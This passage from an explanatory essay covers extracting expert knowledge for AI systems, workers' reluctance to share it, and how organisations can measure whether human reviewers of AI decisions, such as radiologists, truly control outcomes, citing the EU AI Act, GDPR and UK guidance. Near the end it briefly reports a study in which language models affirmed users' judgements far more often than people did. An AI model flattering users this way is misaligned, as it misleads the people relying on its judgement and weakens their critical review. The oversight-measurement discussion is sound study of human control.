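Later methods improved the interview. In cognitive task analysis, for example, an interviewer takes an expert back through real cases and asks what she noticed and decided at each point. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods still depend on what experts can put into words, and on people with the time to analyse it.

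### Learning from what experts do

Their alternative is to skip the interview and show a language model what experts did. They tried this on maths tutoring by text chat. Each example contained the end of a conversation in which a primary-school child made a mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o read 320 of these and had to extract the experts' way of thinking. It came up with eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking questions that lead the student to the mistake, and checking that the student has understood.

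The framework used for comparison came from earlier research in which four expert tutors described their approach in interviews. Its three steps, each with a list of options, are to infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy.

Cho and colleagues then gave people who had never tutored maths one of these guides, another guide or none. The 456 people who remained after exclusions each replied to five new mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the experts' replies to the same mistakes outscored the novices'.

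| Guide the novices received | Experts' average lead (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps the model wrote without seeing examples | 0.48 |
| Three steps the model wrote from examples | 0.46 |
| Eight steps the model wrote from examples | −0.09 |

The last group did significantly better than every other group, and it beat the novices with the interview framework by about 0.5 points. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the experts' behaviour seemed to show more than they had managed to say.

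The last group led the interview group mainly in caring, by 0.8 points. Its lead in usefulness was only about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Around 60% of the last group's replies opened with something like "Good try", probably because the second step told novices to begin that way. The interview framework also lists encouragement, but as one of about ten possible strategies. The experts had therefore been able to describe this strategy, and the model's main contribution may have been to place it where a beginner would use it.

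The format clearly mattered. When the model read the same conversations but had to write exactly three steps, its guide was no better than the one from the interviews. But a long list wasn't enough by itself, since the nine steps the model wrote without any examples also helped no more than the interview guide.

GPT-4o also marked the replies produced with its own guides. Experienced tutors who rated 40 replies agreed with it fairly well overall (correlation 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). No children took part, so nobody knows whether the better-scoring replies would have taught them more. Cho and colleagues tested whether the eight steps raised scores, which doesn't establish that experts think in those steps.

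The model does seem to have learned something about teaching maths. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. When given general teaching tips from college websites instead of the eight steps, it scored about the same overall but 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness.

This method would be harder to use in a hospital. A text chat contains most of the information the tutor had, while a record of a radiologist's decisions leaves out where she looked and what she compared. The model could then find a pattern that fits her decisions but isn't why she made them. Suppose the hospital sends patients with worrying symptoms to its newest scanner, and she calls more of them back because she has read about the symptoms. A model given only the images and her decisions might explain the callbacks as distrust of the new scanner.

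She could at least spot that mistake, because the model's guide is in plain words. Most people find it easier to correct a bad description of their work than to write a good one, so a draft like this might be a useful start to an interview. Cho and colleagues didn't test combining a model's draft with an interview.

### Why written rules fail when a machine follows them

Even good rules may fail when they are given to an AI system. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that experienced staff read a rule in light of what they remember about the times it went wrong, while the AI receives only the rule.

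They give the example of a customer-service rule that tells staff to acknowledge an upset customer's feelings before discussing a solution. One customer keeps asking how much her refund will be, and each expression of sympathy makes her angrier. Li and Zhao find four gaps in rules like this:

- The rule doesn't mention the cases in which it fails.
- Even if it did, someone would have to find out whether this customer wants sympathy or a figure.
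- An instruction to pass "complex cases" to a person doesn't tell that person what to decide.
- After a complaint, the organisation adds a prohibition, such as "don't over-empathise", without working out what it had misjudged.

Their remedy is a form of record they call O-I-B-A-R, for OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. Suppose our hospital has a rule that a scar from lung surgery needs no recall if it looks the same as on an earlier scan. The record might work as follows.

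1. OPEN states the judgement and where it applies: scars from lung surgery, on routine chest scans.
2. IS says when the judgement holds: the line has the same shape and width on both scans.
3. BUT describes a real failure. One patient's line hadn't changed, but the two scans were only four weeks apart, and it turned out to be a slow-growing tumour.
4. Comparing the two shows what the rule left out, which is the time between scans. The record turns this into a question for every future case: how far apart are they?
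5. ACTION is the decision someone takes with the answer, and RESULT is what happened to the patient. A bad result may mean that the minimum interval is too short, or that something else matters that nobody has listed yet.

The third entry has to be an actual failure. "Unless the scar has changed" would only repeat the rule in reverse, while the four-week case adds a fact that isn't in the rule. Ripple-down rules use a similar comparison between two cases, but the expert picks from features the system already records. Li and Zhao want people to be able to add new features.

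The question in the fourth entry also makes the expert's job clearer. Software can look up the dates of two scans without asking her. If the earlier scan came from another hospital without a date, the software can ask her whether the comparison is still good enough to rely on. That question is more useful to her than a message that the case is complex.

Li and Zhao also work out an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a factor that the organisation has missed. Suppose *T* cases in a row reveal no new factor. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next case reveals one is at most:

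*1 − 0.05^(1/T), or roughly 3/T*

After 300 such cases, the limit is about 1%, though many rare exceptions could still be undiscovered. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that staff report the failures they see. If the radiologists stop reporting, new exceptions stop appearing, just as they would if the rules were complete, so the hospital may think they are. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability".

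The paper is purely conceptual. It acknowledges that most of its components are old and proposes experiments to test whether rules in this form lead to fewer mistakes than ordinary rules.

### How experts can help to make themselves unnecessary

Staff have a reason to withhold their knowledge if they think the hospital will use it to replace them. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, explain how such replacement could happen even if nobody planned it.

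Raisch and Krakowski were responding to three popular business books that advised managers to augment people's work rather than automate it. They agree that a manager has to choose between the two for any one task at any one time, but argue that the choice can change over time. When a task is too complex for anyone to write down the rules, the organisation needs its experts to work alongside the machine. The experts supply labelled examples, reject patterns that are only coincidences, and judge each new version of the model. Sometimes this augmentation makes automation possible by producing a model that is good enough to run without the experts.

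In Raisch and Krakowski's example, experienced human-resources managers at the bank JP Morgan Chase spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job candidates' performance. They removed predictors that were statistically biased or socially unacceptable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates using the criteria the managers had settled on. It hoped to make assessments fairer, more consistent and faster, but Raisch and Krakowski report no results.

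The same thing could happen to our radiologist through the records meant to protect her control. Suppose she agrees with the model on 9,990 of the 10,000 scans it scores lowest. The hospital collected these figures to check the model, but a manager can also use them to argue that nobody needs to read those scans. She can't easily use them to defend her job, because she would have agreed even more often if she had signed every letter without looking.

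Raisch and Krakowski say only that augmentation may lead to automation, and they expect organisations to move back from automation to augmentation too. Two cases show how different the outcomes can be.

In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) aimed from the start to replace the expert with an AI agent that would maintain expert quality "without requiring expert oversight". At the engineering company Siemens, users of simulation software often needed a specialist's help to draw a useful chart. The researchers interviewed an expert in the software and an expert in visualisation for about 60 to 90 minutes each.

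The first expert gave the researchers rules they could turn directly into code, such as checking whether a simulation has settled on a stable answer before analysing it. The second gave design principles, such as drawing a dashed line for anything that hasn't settled yet. The researchers put these into the instructions for a language model, but the first charts were still poor, so they had to go back for more rules.

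Twelve evaluators then rated the agent's output on five tasks. It averaged 2.60 out of 3, compared with 0.85 for a language model that could look up manuals and code examples but had none of the experts' rules. This is good evidence that writing down the rules helped. But the evaluators didn't rate any expert's charts on the same scale, so the result doesn't show that the agent matches an expert.

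In one example from Ulan uulu and colleagues, an engineer had drawn settled and unsettled results with identical solid lines. The agent avoided this mistake by following the rule to draw them differently. In another, an expert's chart showed that one odd design used aluminium for most of its parts and had no glue in the battery. The agent made a clearer chart than the basic model did, but it had no way to detect outliers, because the interviews had captured what the experts always do and not how they notice something strange.

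The second case went the other way. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman spent two years following developers who were building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers wanted to keep the hiring experts "out the loop" because they believed an algorithm could learn from the data alone who would do well. But a system built without the experts risked being of little use to the people who had to hire with it. The developers alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and they and the experts eventually arrived at a way of working that combined machine learning with human expertise.

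So experts in hiring helped to automate their own task at one organisation, and at another they came back into a project designed to exclude them. Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common. An expert who returns to a project also doesn't necessarily control its decisions. For example, a recruiter who helps to define a good candidate may influence thousands of applications but be unable to correct any individual rejection.

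### What people hold back

More companies want to turn their workers' knowledge into "agent skills", packages of instructions and examples that an AI agent can use for a certain kind of task. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing would agree to this. Each worked through a realistic problem, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager, explained their reasoning, and answered questions from two simulated colleagues.

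A language model then extracted about 15 points of knowledge from what each participant had written. The participants reviewed these points and decided whether their organisation could store the material for others to reuse. The researchers had told a randomly chosen half that AI systems would reuse it, and the other half that human professionals would. Afterwards, they asked all the participants whether a real public repository could store it too.

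| | AI systems would reuse it | People would reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to share within an organisation | 77% | 97% |
| Agreed to share in the public repository | 60% | 90% |
| Released their written reasoning publicly | 43% | 84% |
| Mentioned being replaced | 17% | 3% |
| Mentioned the benefit to others | 27% | 52% |

Most people were willing to share with AI, but noticeably fewer than were willing to share with colleagues. For the public repository, the gap was largest for written reasoning, which a hospital would most want from its radiologists. In both groups, people who agreed to share within an organisation were less likely to release their conversations than their finished work, often because the conversations contained private information or were easy to misread out of context.

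People in the AI group also expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gives them, and more control over how others would interpret it. One worried about being replaced "because you have trained AI to replace your functions." They said they would be more willing to share if they received credit, and if they could later correct or withdraw what they had shared. Some wanted to stay anonymous, though, so a hospital shouldn't assume that everyone wants their name on a rule.

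Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. They were also paid study participants who could openly refuse. An employee whose manager asks for the same material may not feel able to refuse, but she can hand over something correct and useless, such as "clinical judgement" as the reason for every override. Song and colleagues measured whether people agreed to share, so their figures can't show how often this happens.

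Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, found similar behaviour in a large online experiment with full-time American workers. When workers learned that data about their work could train AI to replicate their expertise, they held back some of what they knew because they worried about their careers. The paper, a preliminary draft, also explains why it is hard to solve this problem by paying workers individually.

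Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists who know much the same things. Each radiologist's records make the model slightly better at replacing any of them, which weakens all ten in pay negotiations. Suppose also that each set of records costs every radiologist $400 a year, including the one who provides it, and that the hospital offers $500 a year per set. Accepting leaves a radiologist $100 better off than refusing, whatever her colleagues do. But if all ten accept, each receives $500 and loses $4,000.

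In Cullen and colleagues' model, giving each worker ownership of her own data therefore stops workers from withholding it but may leave them all worse off. The researchers favour collective ownership. In our example, the ten radiologists could negotiate together and refuse anything below $4,000 each. The hospital would still buy the records if they were worth more than that, and the radiologists would share in the benefit.

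Knowledge management requires experts to be candid about their best methods, which help make them hard to replace, and their worst mistakes, which could count against them at the next appraisal. Li and Zhao describe copier technicians who used to swap stories about difficult repairs. If a company turns such stories into permanent records with names and dates, people may leave out the failures that others most need to hear about.

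A promise not to replace anyone would probably help, and several people in the AI group asked for one. But the records will remain after the manager who made the promise leaves, and the hospital could later sell the model or merge with a rival. A binding agreement would be more convincing, especially if it covers what the hospital may do with the records as well as who keeps their job this year.

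### Training successors and freeing experts for hard cases

Advocates can reply that this is too pessimistic. A radiologist who retires takes her knowledge with her whether or not the hospital has a model, but writing it down can help train her successors. Written knowledge can also be used to answer routine questions, which leaves experts more time for hard cases. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI to have both kinds of effect. It may reduce the value of many people's expertise, but it may also let more people with suitable training do skilled work in fields such as health care and law.

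Cho and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the first half of the reply, because novices with a guide wrote better replies than novices without one. But they wrote those replies immediately after reading the guide, in a single session, and we don't know what they remembered a month later.

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies based on patterns in successful conversations. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced agents gained most, and some of the improvement lasted when the assistant was temporarily unavailable, so they had apparently learned from it. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

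This shows that captured knowledge can spread through an organisation and stay with the people who use it, but not that the knowledge prepares them to supervise a model. A trainee who has learned to follow good suggestions may not be able to recognise a bad one. To find out, researchers would have to train some radiologists with captured cases and others without, then compare how many of a model's mistakes each group corrects.

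There is less evidence that experts will have more time for hard cases. Ulan uulu and colleagues say that their agent frees specialists for more complex work, but they didn't measure how anyone's use of time changed. Raisch and Krakowski likewise say that automation lets managers concentrate on more demanding tasks, but they don't test this in the cases they describe. The radiologists, especially the trainees, would also still need some routine scans to keep in practice.

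Whether the experts benefit also depends on how the hospital uses the time it saves. Suppose the model takes over 80% of the scans, and the remaining 20% take twice as long to read as an average scan. The radiologists' reading time falls to 40% of what it was, so a team of five would need only two people. The hospital could keep all five and have two radiologists independently read each remaining scan, or let three go. The radiologists will probably want to know which the hospital plans to do before they agree to be interviewed.

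## How to tell real control from nominal control

Control is nominal when an expert has the formal right to change a decision but rarely changes a wrong one. Even if the hospital keeps all five radiologists, their signatures won't show whether they would stop a wrong letter. Several laws now include provisions meant to distinguish real human involvement from a token gesture. Some mainly concern procedure, such as whether a trained person had the power to step in, while others concern whether that person affects the outcome.

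### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. The Act divides these duties between the provider, usually the company that built the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages contain the rules most relevant to human control.

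| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to its risks and monitoring |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known limits and oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent, trained reviewers with authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |

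Article 13 would give our hospital much of what it needs for an assumption record. Article 12 is less useful, because the log it requires mainly records what the system did. Only logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, have to identify the people who checked a result. (For those systems, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.) A chest-scan model could probably comply with Article 12 without recording who reviewed a scan or whether they changed anything.

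Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, and requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty will be hard to enforce and that focusing on providers does too little to address how design and context cause the bias. For example, radiologists who are shown a slide about automation bias every year could remember it and still approve the model's mistakes.

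Deployers may also settle for weak evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often cite an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what she may decide, when she should intervene and whom she should alert. These records are better evidence, but they document a procedure and don't show whether the reviewer has control in practice.

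The AI Act's requirements are therefore mostly procedural. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could ask for results as proof. But none of the four articles sets a share of errors that reviewers should catch, or requires anyone to measure the share they do catch. The European Commission promises further guidelines on compliance in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), and these may suggest how to do so.

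These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, which would normally include a chest-scan model. Systems put on the market before their date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that bought its model in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without having to meet these duties.

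An organisation can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft, although data protection law treats human involvement differently.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* explains that such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Since the restriction covers only decisions made without people, an organisation can avoid it by adding a person and has little legal reason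 to care whether that person ever disagrees with the system.

The EU's highest court made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. It argued that it wasn't making decisions, because the bank decided whether to grant the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

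This test depends on what happened to the applicants, not on who signed the refusals. But it measures how much the score influences decisions, which isn't the same as how well anyone reviews it. If a score is right 98% of the time and a loan officer catches every mistake, she will still follow it in 98% of cases. A colleague who rejected a fifth of the scores at random would look far more independent on this test.

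The court also didn't say what percentage counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. However, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop those changes.

### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK

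The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has rewritten this part of it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, allow more automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records. The law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

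The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Helping to design the system doesn't count, and neither does checking occasional cases, because the others receive no review.

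Most of this tests the procedure followed for each decision. It covers the power and knowledge conditions for meaningful control, but barely addresses whether the reviewer is alert or wants to find mistakes. Under the draft, the review should also have an "actual impact on the outcome". Most recommendations may be right, so this can't mean that every review must change the decision. An organisation could show such an impact only by looking at many cases together.

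According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might legally count as automated. The ICO also said reviewers should feel confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, which at least partly addresses motive.

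### The candidates marked red

*Meaningful human involvement* reports what the ICO has since found about how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced. But the evidence suggested that the tools did more than that, since managers concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' answers.

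In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marked each candidate green, amber or red. The manager had been trained to review every application, but read the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the rejections of red candidates were solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job could therefore have been assessed differently, one by a person and the other only by the tool.

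The manager's overall override rate might not have revealed this. In an invented example, the system marks 200 candidates green, which recommends an interview, 500 red, which recommends rejection, and 300 amber, which recommends neither. The manager interviews 80 of the green candidates, turns down the other 120 and rejects everyone marked red.

| Recommendation | Candidates | Overrides | Override rate | Typical time per application |
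|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview (green) | 200 | 120 | 60% | 4 minutes |
| Reject (red) | 500 | 0 | 0% | 3 seconds |
| Both | 700 | 120 | 17% | |

The problem appears only when someone splits the figures by colour, because an overall override rate of 17% looks like independent judgement. The clearest sign is the three seconds spent on each red application, since nobody can read one that fast. The absence of overrides among the reds is more ambiguous, because all 500 applicants might have been unsuitable. To find out, the employer could hide the scores and give a second recruiter 100 of the red applications, chosen at random. If she would interview ten of them, the manager probably rejected about 50 promising people unread.

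In a survey that the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff reported automating rejections entirely. Employers that acknowledge full automation can see that they need the legal safeguards for automated decisions, but an employer that counts a glance as a review may not realise that those safeguards apply.

### What time and override rates can miss

Time per case is easy to record, and very short times are strong evidence that a review was nominal. In a Business Today column, a partner at KPMG in India warns that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. For one person working eight hours, the time for each decision would fall from almost ten minutes to less than one. A manager can make this calculation before introducing the system. But long times are only weak evidence of real control, because a radiologist can study a scan carefully and still defer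 to the model.

The override rate has a deeper problem, which remains even after the hospital splits the rate by type of recommendation. Suppose the radiologist from the earlier example, Reviewer A, and a second radiologist each review 1,000 recommendations from a model that is right on 900 of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 55 | 55 |
| Corrective overrides | 25 | 45 |
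| Harmful overrides | 30 | 10 |
| Final decisions right | 895 | 935 |
| Model's errors corrected | 25% | 45% |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Both reviewers override 5.5% of recommendations, but A makes the results slightly worse than the model's and B makes them much better. A third reviewer who reversed 55 recommendations at random would have the same override rate. About five or six of her overrides would correct errors, and she would end up with roughly 856 correct decisions.

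A target for overrides would be a mistake for the same reason. If the hospital required everyone to override at least 5%, the third reviewer would meet the target without opening a scan. A radiologist whose 30 overrides all corrected errors would miss the target despite getting 930 decisions right.

A better measure is how often a reviewer agrees with the model when it is wrong. A accepts 75 of the 100 errors and B accepts 55. So even with B, more than half of the patients whose scans the model misreads get the wrong letter. B's control is meaningful only if she catches as many errors as the hospital needs her to, and the hospital should set that number before it sees her results. It also has to count harmful overrides, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 errors but also overturn every correct recommendation.

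The hospital will learn more if it also knows what each radiologist thought before she saw the model's answer. Campagner and colleagues distinguish two ways of accepting an error. In "detrimental over-reliance" the expert was right at first and gave up her answer, and in "detrimental reliance" she was wrong from the start. Of the 75 errors that A accepts, 35 are over-reliance and 40 are reliance. A different screen might help her keep the 35 answers she gave up, but for the other 40 scans she needs more training or a second reader.

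All of this requires somebody to know the right answer, which takes time because patients have to be followed up. If the model is wrong on 1% of scans, the hospital has to follow up 1,000 patients to find about ten errors. Ten cases are too few to learn much about one radiologist, let alone five.

### Planting known errors

The hospital can get more cases by planting seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong recommendation, among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then shows the screener a message that the threat was fictional.

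A test in our hospital might work as follows:

1. Someone collects old scans whose outcome is known and on which the model was wrong, including missed cancers and false alarms.
2. The software adds one of these scans to a radiologist's list each day, with the model's wrong recommendation and a complete patient file.
3. It also adds old scans on which the model was right, so that the hospital can count harmful overrides.
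4. The radiologist decides as usual. The software then reveals the test and makes sure that no letter goes out.
5. After six working weeks, she has seen 30 seeded errors.

Suppose she catches 24 of the 30, or 80%. Another 30 cases might have gone differently, so the hospital should calculate a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to do this for small samples:

*(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

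Here *p* is the share she caught (0.8), *n* is the number of seeded errors (30), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.766 plus or minus 0.139, or about 63% to 90%. If the hospital had promised that its radiologists would catch three-quarters of the model's errors, this result wouldn't show that she meets that standard.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
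| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 150 | 120 | 73% to 86% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

The hospital could reach 150 by combining five radiologists' results. This would give a fairly good estimate for the department, but the average could hide one person who misses half the errors. The interval also treats the cases as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger when the same few people read them all.

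More cases can't fix an unrealistic test. If the hospital takes obvious cancers and attaches a score of 5 out of 100, almost anyone will notice. Using the model's real mistakes is better, but the hospital has only those that somebody eventually found. The ones everybody missed are probably harder to spot, so the test may overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. It also can't include faults that haven't happened yet, such as errors caused by next year's scanner.

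Planting errors also makes them more common, which may make them easier to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If our radiologist reads a hundred scans a day and the model is wrong on 0.1% of them, one planted error a day makes errors eleven times as common. Her score would then be a poor guide to how well she catches errors when none are planted.

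A radiologist may also behave differently when she knows she is being tested, so a test announced for March may not show how well she works in other months. The hospital could keep the test secret, but radiologists who found out would have good reason to feel deceived. It seems more sensible to tell them that the software always plants a few errors, but never to say which scans are affected. The extra alertness would then be part of normal work, and it might be one of the main benefits.

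Testing once isn't enough, because performance may change as people get used to the model. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on tools that give direct answers to save time, and later became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure. These tests, too, need a large number of seeded errors. If a radiologist caught 27 of 30 in January and 21 of 30 in July, the fall from 90% to 70% would be worrying but could still be due to chance.

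### Working without the model, and changing it

Seeded errors don't show why a reviewer misses something. She may no longer recognise a faint nodule, or she may recognise it but defer to the model. To tell these apart, the hospital can hide the model's output on a random sample of scans and compare her answers with the follow-up results. A steady decline in her accuracy on these scans over several years would suggest deskilling.

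Good unaided performance doesn't prove that an expert is in control, because she might give up right answers once she sees the model's, as some physicians did in the heart-sound trial. Conversely, a radiologist might miss small nodules when she works alone but be very good at rejecting the model's false marks.

These measures concern single cases. An expert can also have some control over the system itself, and the simplest sign of this is the share of recorded objections that led to a change. Suppose the radiologists report 40 problems in a year. The hospital raises a threshold in response to one report, adds a warning in response to another and does nothing about the other 38. At 5%, reporting a problem seems close to useless, and the radiologists will probably stop. The clinicians who typed complaints about broken drug alerts were in this position, and this measure would have shown it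 long before researchers searched the comments.

A high share of objections leading to changes isn't necessarily good, because some objections are wrong. If the hospital had accepted every claim that the model marks harmless bone, it would have hidden the three real nodules near the ribs. The share is also easy to inflate by counting small changes, such as new wording on a button. The hospital could have someone outside the department judge which objections were justified, then report how many of those led to a change and how long it took. It should also track the total number of objections, since having none could mean that the model makes no mistakes or that staff have given up reporting them.

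### The people around the reviewer

Most of these measures treat control as something that one radiologist has or lacks. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues against thinking about oversight this way. She draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law depends on networks of social interaction. If so, an expert's ability to oversee a model also depends on those networks. Banks considers the expert's relationships with other professionals, developers and the people affected by the expert's decisions.

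Experts often settle a doubtful case by asking a colleague, and Banks worries that a confident score will make this seem unnecessary. A radiologist unsure about a shadow might once have called someone over, but with "cancer: 4%" on the screen she may not bother. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. She fears that professionals who get used to such agreement will find it harder to accept criticism from each other. The study was about chatbots, so it applies only loosely to a model that scores scans.

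Developers matter because neither they nor the professionals know enough alone. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work, not just interview a few experts. Professionals can in turn help select and correct data and monitor the model. In our hospital, the radiologists know about the ribs and the developers know why the model marks them. A radiologist who can call somebody at the company has a kind of control that a training course would not give her.

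Managers are just as important, since they set the workload and decide what happens to someone who slows the queue. Spatola argues that when time is short and managers reward output, deferring to the machine becomes the rational choice. A hospital can test this. Suppose a radiologist catches 27 of 30 seeded errors on quiet days but only 18 of 30 on busy ones. That difference is unlikely to be chance, and retraining her would be the wrong response, because she has shown she can find the errors when she has time.

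Banks's essay is a theoretical argument with no measurements of its own. Good relationships can also spread mistakes, as when a whole department learns to dismiss marks near the ribs. But her view can be tested. If she is right, radiologists who are allowed to consult a colleague should catch more seeded errors than those who have to decide alone, and the advantage should shrink in departments where people have stopped talking about cases.

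The people affected by a decision may know something that none of the professionals do. A man who receives an all-clear letter may have started coughing up blood since his scan. If he can reach somebody with the power to reopen his case, the hospital can catch an error that both the model and the radiologist missed. The UK rules require organisations to let people contest automated decisions, but a hospital whose radiologists sign every letter may assume that it is exempt. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for systems in the group that includes hiring and credit, so it wouldn't normally cover a chest-scan model.

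The hospital could offer this anyway and count how many challenges reach a radiologist and how many change the result. Patients who challenge a result aren't a random sample, since those who trust the letter completely will never call. Still, challenges are one of the few sources of evidence about wrong all-clears that don't depend on the reviewer noticing her own mistake.
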